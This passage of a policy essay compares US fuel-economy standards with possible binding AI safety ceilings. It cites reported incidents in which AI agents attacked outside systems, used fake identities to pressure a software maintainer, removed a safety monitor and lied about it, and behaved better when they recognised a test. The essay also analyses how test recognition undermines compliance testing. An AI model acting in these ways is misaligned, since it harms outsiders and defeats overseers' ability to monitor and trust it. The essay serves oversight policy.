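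Both results could be right. Drivers see gasoline prices on large signs every day and hear about it when they jump, but a correction of one or two mpg on a window sticker is much easier to miss. A fuel-economy standard usually works through similarly small changes in mpg, a few percent at a time, so the Hyundai and Kia case is probably the closer guide to how buyers would value the improvement.

### Greene's sluggish market

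Economists who dislike the standards often ask why carmakers would not supply better mpg without them if it were worth having. Greene's reply starts from his estimate that choosing between 30 and 40 mpg changes a buyer's net costs by only about $100, because a car that saves $200 a year on fuel also costs more to build. He got a similar result from the industry's own cost data, though over a range of only about 5 mpg.

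Finding that $100 would take a lot of work. The window sticker gives two mpg figures but doesn't show how much of the car's price went toward fuel economy. A careful buyer would have to estimate that cost, along with future gasoline prices, annual mileage and what the next owner will pay for good mpg. Greene thinks most people sensibly settle for a car that is good enough on fuel and save their effort for size, price and reliability.

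Raising a car's fuel economy by 10 mpg takes a new engine and gearbox, a new body and many smaller parts, and a carmaker has to do this across its whole range to raise its fleet average. Greene argues from two estimates that this is less risky for a carmaker when every firm has to do it. A 1 percent rise in one model's price cuts its sales by about 5 percent, while a 1 percent rise in the price of all new cars cuts total sales by only about 1 percent. Suppose a redesign of a $20,000 car costs buyers $400 more than it is worth to them. If only one firm made this mistake, it could lose around 10 percent of that model's sales, but if every firm made it, each would lose about 2 percent.

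This explains well why a market might stay where it is, but the flat curve depends on Greene's assumption that buyers discount future fuel savings at 20 percent a year. At that rate, saving $200 a year for ten years is worth about $840 today. At 5 percent it is worth about $1,540, and the 40 mpg car's advantage over the 30 mpg one would be $700 larger than his charts show. For buyers who can borrow at 5 percent, the curve isn't flat, and they are missing a real gain. If 20 percent is the right rate, a standard does buyers little good or harm, and the case for it has to rest on oil imports and pollution.

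Carmakers have also done more to save fuel without being forced to than Greene's account suggests. Toyota and Honda exceeded the standards for decades, though they had started with small cars. From 2005 to 2009, expensive gasoline seems to have been enough to direct most technical progress toward saving fuel.

### The rebound effect

Better mpg makes each mile cheaper, so people drive a little more, which uses up part of the fuel saved. Economists call this the rebound effect. Fuel use F equals miles M divided by mpg E, and the fuel cost of a mile is the gasoline price P divided by E. If a 1 percent fall in the cost per mile raises driving by r percent, then for small changes

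percentage cut in F = (1 − r) × percentage gain in E

and r is the size of the rebound. Take a driver who covers 12,000 miles a year and goes from 25 mpg to 30. With no rebound, fuel use falls from 480 gallons to 400. If r is 0.1, the driver covers about 220 extra miles and uses 407. If r is 0.2, it is about 445 extra miles and 415 gallons.

Small and Van Dender put the rebound effect at 4.5 percent in the short run and 22.2 percent in the long run, averaged over 1966 to 2001. At the incomes and fuel prices of 1997 to 2001, it was only 2.2 and 10.7 percent. They think it shrinks as people get richer because travel time then matters more to them relative to the price of fuel. Most other estimates are similar. Stapleton describes a review of 17 studies, nearly all American, in which most put the long-run effect between 10 and 30 percent. Estimates from single-year household surveys range from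 4 to 87 percent, but gasoline prices in these surveys differ mainly between states, which also differ in congestion and in how far apart people live, so the effect of price is hard to isolate.

Even 10 percent may be too high an estimate of the rebound. Most researchers infer the rebound from how driving responds to gasoline prices, assuming that people respond to better mpg as they do to cheaper fuel. Greene tested that assumption in *Rebound 2007* with national data from 1966 to 2007. He found that driving responded to the gasoline price, but he found no direct effect of fuel efficiency. But Small and Van Dender's estimates suggest, less firmly, that the rebound grows when fuel is expensive, so it may be larger in 2026 than it was in 2001. On any of these estimates, most of a standard's fuel savings remain after the extra driving. That driving still adds to traffic and accidents, which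 a gasoline tax would reduce.

### Standards against a fuel tax

A gasoline tax gives all drivers, including those who keep their old cars, a reason to save fuel by driving less, selling a pickup or moving closer to work. A fuel-economy standard affects only new vehicles. Economists therefore expect a tax to save the same amount of fuel at a lower cost. Estimates support this, but they vary widely on how much lower the cost would be. "Cost" here means losses to buyers and carmakers, before counting any benefit from lower oil imports or cleaner air.

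The harshest estimate comes from Kleit (2002), *Short- and Long-Range Impacts of Increases in the Corporate Average Fuel Economy*, a report that General Motors paid for. He calculated that requiring carmakers to raise mpg by 1 within about three years, too soon to redesign anything, would cost $33.9 billion a year, or $5.85 per gallon saved. A tax of 23 cents a gallon would save as much fuel for $670 million, a fiftieth of the cost. If carmakers had time to improve their engines, a 3 mpg increase would cost about $3 billion a year, or 58 cents per gallon saved, and an 11-cent tax would save as much fuel for an eleventh of that. Crandall's estimate for the 1980s, as the Mackinac Center reports it, was close to Kleit's long-run figure, at 63 cents a gallon.

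The short-run number is hard to take seriously as a forecast. At about 16 million vehicles a year, it comes to more than $2,000 per vehicle, while the fine for missing the standard by 1 mpg was $55 per vehicle. Kleit assumed that General Motors, Ford and Chrysler would never pay the fine, whatever it cost to comply. But his result shows how wasteful a standard becomes when firms only have time to shift sales toward small cars.

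Jacobsen (2012), in *Evaluating U.S. Fuel Economy Standards*, built a more realistic model of the firms, using data from 1997 to 2001, when gasoline was cheap. Each firm sets prices to earn as much as it can. If it misses the standard, it pays the fine and also a fixed cost in lawsuits, bad publicity and lost political goodwill, which differs from firm to firm. The firms then fall into three groups:

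- Some would beat the standard anyway, so they ignore it.
- Some, mostly makers of expensive cars, lose little by breaking the rule and pay the fine.
- Ford, General Motors and Chrysler find a violation too costly, so they sell just enough efficient vehicles to comply.

A tighter standard therefore hurts almost only the three American firms. When they cut back on large, powerful vehicles, firms from the other two groups sell more of them, and some of the fuel savings disappear. Jacobsen estimated that raising the standard by 1 mpg would cut gasoline use by 3 percent in the long run, at three to six times the cost of a tax. He cites a comparable study by Austin and Dinan that found a tax cost 60 to 70 percent less than a standard, making the standard about three times as expensive.

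Nearly half of the cost of fuel-economy standards in Jacobsen's model, before counting any benefits, comes from used cars. Richer households buy more new vehicles, so they bear most of the cost at first. But fewer large new vehicles now means fewer large used ones in ten years, which raises their prices. Lower-income families buy those used vehicles, and over time they lose proportionally more than the rich. Earlier studies missed this because they looked only at new cars.

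The firms Jacobsen studied were under real pressure from the standards, unlike those in Anderson and Sallee's study. Jacobsen attributes the difference to fuel prices, which were low in his years and high in many of theirs. That seems plausible, and it means no single cost figure can describe the standards in general, because the same rule costs more when buyers want large vehicles.

The comparison also depends heavily on whether buyers value fuel savings properly. Kleit assumes that they do, and that carmakers already supply all the fuel economy buyers will pay for. Any further improvement is then a loss by definition, apart from the benefits to everyone else, which he puts at 26 cents a gallon, a figure from a National Research Council report. But if gasoline costs $1.50 a gallon and buyers count only four-fifths of what they will spend on it, each gallon saved brings them about 30 cents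 that Kleit leaves out. Together with his 26 cents, that offsets nearly all of his long-run cost of 58 cents. If buyers count only 40 cents of each dollar, the top of Gillingham and colleagues' range, the missing benefit is 90 cents a gallon and the 3 mpg standard leaves buyers better off.

Buyers who overlook fuel costs also weaken the tax. A driver who counts only 40 cents of each dollar of fuel costs when choosing a car treats a 23-cent tax like one of 9 cents, but still pays the full 23 cents at the pump. The tax would keep its advantage in reducing driving but lose much of its effect on which cars people buy, so it would have to be larger to save the same amount of fuel. In *The Elusive Effects of CAFE Standards*, Small varied assumptions of this kind in the Department of Energy's model of the national energy system. The results were especially sensitive to how buyers value fuel savings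 and to the future price of oil.

The evidence that standards raised mpg while gasoline was getting cheaper is about what carmakers built, so it doesn't depend on whether buyers were glad of the change. But anyone who calls the standards a bargain or a waste is also making a claim about how carefully people consider fuel costs when they buy a car, and the best studies still reach different conclusions about that.

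## What the record suggests for binding AI safety targets

A CAFE-style rule for AI would require the companies that build the most capable models to reach a measured safety result by a set date, and let them choose the method. Congress took this approach to fuel economy in 1975, when it set a target of 27.5 mpg for 1985 without a full plan for reaching it. Carmakers had a settled test, a decade of notice and a range of technology that engineers already understood. AI developers have some of the techniques they would need, but they don't have a settled test for safety.

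### Proposals that come close

Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group, wants a federal regulator to set minimum standards for developers' safety practices and raise them in cycles. According to ARI's *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* (2026), "Proven feasibility informs the floor but does not cap it." If one developer demonstrates a stronger safeguard, the regulator can demand more of everyone in the next cycle. NHTSA did the reverse for trucks in the 1980s by setting a standard that Ford, the weakest large firm, could reach. ARI's approach also gives developers a reason not to demonstrate better safeguards, because doing so raises their own future requirements.

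A rule could also use a condition in place of a date. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, argues for common measures of AI progress and shared safety standards. He wants developers to agree on limits they won't cross until they can understand and monitor AI behavior much better. His example of a milestone, reported in The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric* (2026), is a successor to the current method of monitoring a model by reading its written reasoning. That would be technology-forcing, since developers would have to produce something they don't yet have. But companies would join by choice, and Pachocki set no first limit or date, as PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* points out.

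*The case for mandatory pre-deployment safety audits*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, argues that outsiders should set binding standards and that no company should release a model without an independent finding that it meets them. It claims that competitive pressure can't weaken such a standard. The CAFE record gives reason to doubt this, since General Motors and Ford got a binding standard lowered in 1985 after they fell short of it.

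One objection is that nobody knows what to require. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) found that many governance efforts had not yet turned their goals into concrete, effective requirements. It also listed as an open question which properties of a system indicate risk reliably enough to base regulation on. AI Frontiers' *Catalytic Regulation* objects on political grounds that mandates have little organized support in the United States, and it recommends rewarding safety through tax credits and government purchasing.

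### What current laws require

California's SB 53 requires the largest developers to produce safety frameworks, report incidents, set up internal governance and protect whistleblowers, according to Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law*. New York and Illinois have also passed frontier AI laws. ARI's *The path for federal frontier AI governance* says that no existing law requires a developer's safety practices to be adequate to the risks. In May, OpenAI (2026) published one framework explaining how it meets both the California law and the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI. One framework can cover both because complying with either mainly means describing precautions and following them.

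If CAFE had worked this way, General Motors would have had to publish a plan for saving fuel and report its failures, but no law would have set the miles per gallon it had to reach.

California added two laws in September. SB 813 creates a process for designating independent organizations that can assess AI risks, but it doesn't itself require developers to hire them, according to Diario TI's *OpenAI pide reglas federales obligatorias para la seguridad de la IA avanzada* (2026). AB 1405 creates a register of AI auditors, and from 2029 only registered auditors may carry out the audits the law covers.

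OpenAI has asked for more than this. On September 28, its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* said that structured safety documentation "should be required" before a company continues any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model earns rewards for completing tasks. Ideally the documentation would be a safety case, which Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) define in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. OpenAI admits that it can't yet make a safety case as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power.

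Requiring a safety case comes closer to regulating an outcome than requiring a published framework does, because the developer has to argue that the remaining risk is acceptable. But someone still has to judge that argument, whereas under CAFE officials only had to compare a carmaker's average with the standard.

### A ceiling on unauthorized actions

Suppose a law set a numerical target for AI agents, which are models that work through many steps by themselves using software tools. The law would cap the number of test runs per 1,000 in which an agent takes at least one unauthorized action, and lower the cap over time.

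*Incident Report* (2026), from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), provides a starting figure. In July, AISI ran a cybersecurity challenge 122 times with agents based on seven models. In 10 of those runs, an agent went beyond the test and acted on the live internet against real people or organizations. In the worst case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into an open-source project and used fake identities to press the maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no resulting harm.

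| Model | Runs | Runs with an unauthorized action | Rate per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 209 |
| OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 29 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |
| All | 122 | 10 | 82 |

These rates are weak evidence about ordinary use. AISI deliberately gave the agents internet access and switched off the filters that normally block misuse. Some prompts also wrongly implied that the task had no permitted solution, though agents sometimes broke the rules even with correct instructions. The sample is also small. If the runs were independent, the true overall rate could be from about 45 to 145 per 1,000. They weren't fully independent, because one agent left public instructions that later agents found and used.

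A developer that wants to prove a low rate faces a harder statistical problem. If an agent acts without permission in a share p of runs, the chance that n independent runs are all clean is

(1 − p)ⁿ

If a tester sees no events in n runs, they can be 95 percent confident that the rate is below about 3/n. This is because, for a small rate p, the chance of seeing no events in n runs falls to about 5 percent when pn is about 3 (e⁻³ is about 0.05). The 44 clean runs of the other five models, taken together, show only that their combined rate was probably below about 68 per 1,000, so they could still be worse than GPT-5.6 Sol.

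The schedule below is invented, but the number of runs follows from the formula.

| Year of the rule | Ceiling per 1,000 runs | Clean runs needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 75 |
| 2 | 10 | 300 |
| 3 | 1 | 3,000 |
| 4 | 0.1 | 30,000 |

The last ceiling allows an unauthorized action in one run in 10,000. Passing would take about 30,000 runs with no unauthorized actions, or about 47,000 with one. An agent whose true rate is at the ceiling would have only a 5 percent chance of completing 30,000 runs without an unauthorized action. For an even chance, its true rate would have to be about 1 in 43,000, so developers would need to beat the ceiling by a factor of about four.

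At $100 a run, 30,000 runs would cost $3 million, which the companies ARI wants to cover can afford, since they spend at least $100 million a year on training. The reduction itself is more demanding. Going from 82 to 0.1 per 1,000 is a cut of more than 99.8 percent, while the increase from 15.8 to 27.5 mpg cut fuel use per mile by 43 percent.

### Estimates before the number

In 1974 engineers estimated that known changes to cars could deliver more than half of the fuel-economy increase Congress later required. AI developers have known safety measures too. OpenAI tightened its controls after its agents broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face in July. According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), it now trains frontier models without live internet access and isolates them in several layers of restricted environments. It also monitors the models while they work, which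 adds an estimated 20 percent to the computing needed to run them, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026). The same article reports that the stricter security caused significant research delays.

A legislature would also need to know how much each safeguard reduces unauthorized actions, just as engineers could say that a new valve system saves 2 or 3 percent of a car's fuel. AISI or a similar body could measure this by repeating its challenge with one safeguard added at a time. This would take more than 122 runs. With a starting rate of 82 per 1,000, the body would need roughly 530 runs with a safeguard and 530 without it to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a halving of the rate.

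The known measures mostly restrict what an agent can reach. Developers know much less about how to make a model behave well when it could misbehave. OpenAI says it "cannot yet fully rely on alignment to prevent harm", where alignment means training a model to act as people intend. So a ceiling that developers can meet through isolation and monitoring has about as much engineering support as fuel-economy improvements had in 1974. Meeting a ceiling on what a model does with internet access would be more like achieving the last 5 mpg of the 1985 standard, for which Congress had no list of parts, and might be much harder.

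The law would have to specify which of these it meant. If AISI had cut off internet access, its count of actions against outsiders would have fallen to nearly zero even if the models had not improved.

### A test that models can recognize

CAFE scores overstate real-world mileage, but the test has stayed the same since 1975, and a car that scores well generally does well on the road. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2025) explains why vehicle tests deserve this trust and AI tests don't. Engineers have a physical theory of crashes, so they can expect a car that withstands a crash at 100 km/h to withstand a slower one. They have no comparable theory of what determines a model's output. A model can pass a benchmark and still behave unsafely in daily use.

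In July, OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) described a case of this. During limited internal use of a model built for long tasks, the company saw failures that its existing tests had missed, so it paused access and wrote new tests. That was sensible, but if regulators keep replacing the test, rates measured three years apart will no longer mean the same thing.

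Models can also detect that they are being tested. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, and OpenAI reported in September 2025 that models behave better when they classify a situation as a test. Volkswagen's diesels detected emissions tests only because its engineers had written software to do it, which investigators could find. A model can detect a test without anyone programming it to, so there may be no separate piece of code to find.

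Suppose a model recognizes 99 percent of its test runs as tests and takes no unauthorized actions in them. In the other 1 percent, it takes an unauthorized action once in 1,000 runs. We would then expect 0.3 such actions in 30,000 test runs, so there is a 74 percent chance that testing records none. If the model doesn't mistake real work for a test, its rate in use is 1 in 1,000, ten times the ceiling. Running more tests of the same kind would give a more precise estimate of its rate in tests, not its rate in use.

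OpenAI's September guidelines offer a partial remedy. They call for developers to track whether models recognize tests and to set thresholds that block progress, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. A law could similarly reject any test result if the model recognized more than a small share of the runs as tests. This works only while recognition leaves traces that people can read. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits* reports that Pachocki expects models to become more aware of evaluation and today's alignment audits to get worse. In AISI's case the evidence was mixed, and the institute still can't say how far the agent believed the scenario was fictional.

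The count also depends on how many unauthorized actions reviewers catch. If they catch only half, supporting the same claim takes 60,000 runs with no unauthorized actions detected. In October, OpenAI said that an agent had removed a safety monitor from code and lied about it, according to The Vanguard USA.

Regulators could check test results against incidents in real use, which ARI's plan would require developers to report. EPA corrects the fuel economy on the window sticker to reflect real driving, but not the figure that determines CAFE compliance. For AI, test results and real use could differ by a factor of ten or more, so a safety target based on uncorrected test results would not serve its purpose.

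### Safer agents that do more

After 1985, carmakers used most of their efficiency gains to make vehicles more powerful and heavier. AI developers could use safety gains in a similar way. Suppose a new safeguard halves the number of unauthorized actions agents take per hour of work. A developer whose agents work for one hour at a time could keep that limit and halve the number per run, or it could let them work for two hours, which would make them more useful but leave the number per run unchanged.

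A ceiling that falls every year would capture more of the progress than the frozen car standard did, but it still wouldn't limit the total number of unauthorized actions. If the rate drops from 10 to 1 per 1,000 runs while use grows a hundredfold, the total rises tenfold. CAFE has the same weakness because it regulates miles per gallon but not how many miles people drive.

Pachocki's proposal deals with the problem more directly because it would hold back capability until monitoring improves, whereas CAFE never limited horsepower. But capability is hard to measure. Perplexity, the main measure he suggests, describes how well a model predicts text, and lower scores are better. On the logarithmic scale OpenAI uses, GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, and the company says abilities it calls transformative in mathematics and cybersecurity appeared below 0.8.

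The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, supports publishing perplexity scores but notes that they cover only the first stage of training. The scores of GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 differ little, though GPT-5.2 came out almost three years later and was far more capable. Nearly all the progress between them came from later stages, so a limit based on perplexity alone would have reflected very little of it. Scores also vary with how a company divides text into units and which data it uses, so two companies' numbers may not be comparable. Pachocki acknowledges most of these weaknesses and wants to combine perplexity with other measures.

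### Who and what the rule covers

A threshold in AI rules could create the same problem as the easier fuel-economy rule for trucks. ARI would cover a developer that has trained, or started training, a model with at least 10²⁶ arithmetic operations and has spent at least $100 million on training in the past year. A company with efficient methods could train a very capable model just below the first threshold. ARI therefore wants the regulator to adjust that threshold regularly and eventually define frontier models by what they can do. It would also close another gap by applying the rules to models that a company uses only internally.

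Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, propose regulating large developers as companies, instead of regulating particular models or uses. Developers would gain less from reshaping a product under such a rule, because it would cover the whole company whatever it called its model. Subaru could escape the car standard by raising the Outback's suspension, but that change would not have exempted it from a rule that applied to the company itself.

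It also matters which firms a rule covers. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (2025) presents a theoretical model in which one firm creates a general-purpose AI system and another adapts it for a particular use. In that model, weak rules that apply only to the second firm can make the final product less safe than no rules would.

The word "unauthorized" could become an even easier way around the ceiling, because a developer could give its agents such broad permissions that fewer of their actions would break a rule. AISI's own instructions did not specifically tell its agents to avoid deceiving people, because it had not been clear that well-trained models needed to be told. The law would need to list acts that no company could authorize, such as attacking systems outside the test or creating false identities.

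### Averages and severe accidents

CAFE lets a carmaker's efficient models offset its less efficient ones, which kept down the cost of compliance. This does no harm for oil consumption, because a gallon counts the same whichever car burns it. Allowing such offsets in a safety target would be a serious mistake, because a developer could meet the target on average while running a model that far exceeds it. Suppose a developer does 99 percent of its runs with a model that never misbehaves and 1 percent with a model that misbehaves in 10 runs per 1,000. Its average is 0.1 per 1,000, which meets the strictest ceiling in the schedule. Similarly, AISI's overall figure is 82, but the rate for Mythos 5 is 209.

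A safety ceiling therefore has to apply to every model, without credits that a company can save or buy. Developers would lose the flexibility that helped make CAFE acceptable to carmakers, and a single model that exceeded the ceiling could put a company out of compliance.

Counting runs also gives a stray message to an outsider the same weight as a successful attack on software that millions of people use. The law could set a much lower ceiling for severe actions, but a lower ceiling takes more runs to verify. A bound of one in a million takes about 3 million clean runs, under test conditions close enough to real use for the results to apply. Testing alone can't provide that evidence for the worst accidents, so regulators would have to rely on the arguments a safety case is meant to supply about why an accident is unlikely and what would contain it.

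### Fines, stops and the temptation to relax

CAFE fines were low enough that some carmakers paid them instead of complying, until Congress set the fines to zero. An AI fine would fail in the same way if it cost less than compliance. For example, a developer would have little financial reason to spend $50 million a year on monitoring to avoid a $10 million fine. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* finds that suitable standards for both kinds of firm can improve safety and performance together, but its model assumes strict penalties for firms that don't comply.

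The alternative to a fine is to prevent the company from using or releasing the model. ARI would have developers write the conditions for stopping into their safety frameworks and would let senior officials issue emergency orders that lapse after 72 hours unless the government goes to court. For companies competing to release models first, a delay may do more harm than any plausible fine.

But a stop is also hard to impose on a whole industry. If the leading AI developers all exceeded a ceiling in the same year, regulators would face the kind of pressure that led NHTSA to lower the car standard in 1985. Smaller penalties might be easier to enforce. A developer whose model exceeded the ceiling could keep selling it, but only without internet access or under closer human supervision.

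A binding rule has a clear advantage over company promises because it applies to every company at once. Under OpenAI's safety framework, as quoted by AINews, if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, "we may adjust our requirements." Each company that reserves this right ties its own standard to that of its least careful competitor. Greene's argument for making every carmaker redesign at once applies here too.

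### Surviving a change of government

New administrations have repeatedly rewritten the fuel-economy standards. ARI's plan would guard against this by barring the regulator from accepting lower safety margins than in the previous cycle. Such a clause would probably have blocked the reductions of 1985 and 2026, but it couldn't have stopped Congress from removing the fine in 2025.

ARI's plan would also expire after nine years unless Congress renewed it. With the same provision, the 1975 Act would have needed renewal by December 1984, when the first cars that had to average 27.5 mpg were already on sale. Gasoline was getting cheaper, and Congress might well have let the law expire. An expiry date is reasonable because AI changes quickly, but it should fall well after the hardest target takes effect.

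Political support for AI rules has already shifted more than once. According to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, many policymakers made safety a priority in 2023, and OpenAI favored licensing powerful models. The federal government later opposed state attempts to regulate them. By September 2026, after several incidents with AI agents, OpenAI was again calling for mandatory national rules. A schedule as long as the 1975 Act's would have to last through several such reversals.

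Tax credits and purchasing rules avoid the fight over mandates, but they aren't more durable. Congress ended the tax credit for electric cars the same year it removed the fine for missing CAFE standards.

State laws could provide some protection, as California's did when carmakers accepted the federal standards of 2010 and 2012. ARI would leave states free to go beyond the federal minimum. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (2026), Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, hopes that states will agree on common safeguards that Congress can later adopt, which he calls "reverse federalism". This approach would give developers a reason to prefer one federal rule, though Congress could override state laws it disliked.

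### The cost of waiting

The history of cars suggests that companies may not use a good method just because it exists. Lock-up clutches, for example, were 25 years old before they became common. Waiting until researchers have found reliable and cheap AI safety methods before requiring them may therefore not be the safer choice.

Expensive gasoline gave car buyers a reason to want efficiency. AI developers face some similar pressure because customers want agents they can trust, but much of the harm from an unauthorized action falls on people who never bought the product. An incident can act like an oil shock. OpenAI paused training and tightened its controls after the Hugging Face attack, although no law required it to. A few quiet years could weaken that caution, as cheap gasoline weakened carmakers' interest in fuel economy.

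Lehane argues that "the greater risk now is waiting too long" to take a first step, and that companies should meet safety bars even if they must slow capability growth. Pachocki expects that AI could help produce a rush of advances in training "as soon as 2027", and doubts that progress in monitoring will keep up. Both men work for a company that would benefit from rules that also bind its rivals, and such forecasts are uncertain. But if they are even roughly right, ten years' notice of a safety target would be far too long.

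A target set too early also has drawbacks. If no developer can meet it, people may wait longer for useful products and for the medical research that Lehane hopes AI will speed up. The balance still favors acting early, because regulators can relax an unrealistic target but cannot undo a severe accident. However, each relaxation gives companies a reason to expect another.

The schedule for isolation and monitoring could start soon, because developers already use these methods and know something about their cost. A calendar date makes less sense for the behavior of models with open access. Carmakers in 1975 were building much the same product they would sell in 1985, but AI developers may or may not have far more capable models in two years. If each lower ceiling were tied to a level of capability instead, it would take effect when the danger arises, provided that regulators can measure that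 level before a company passes it.
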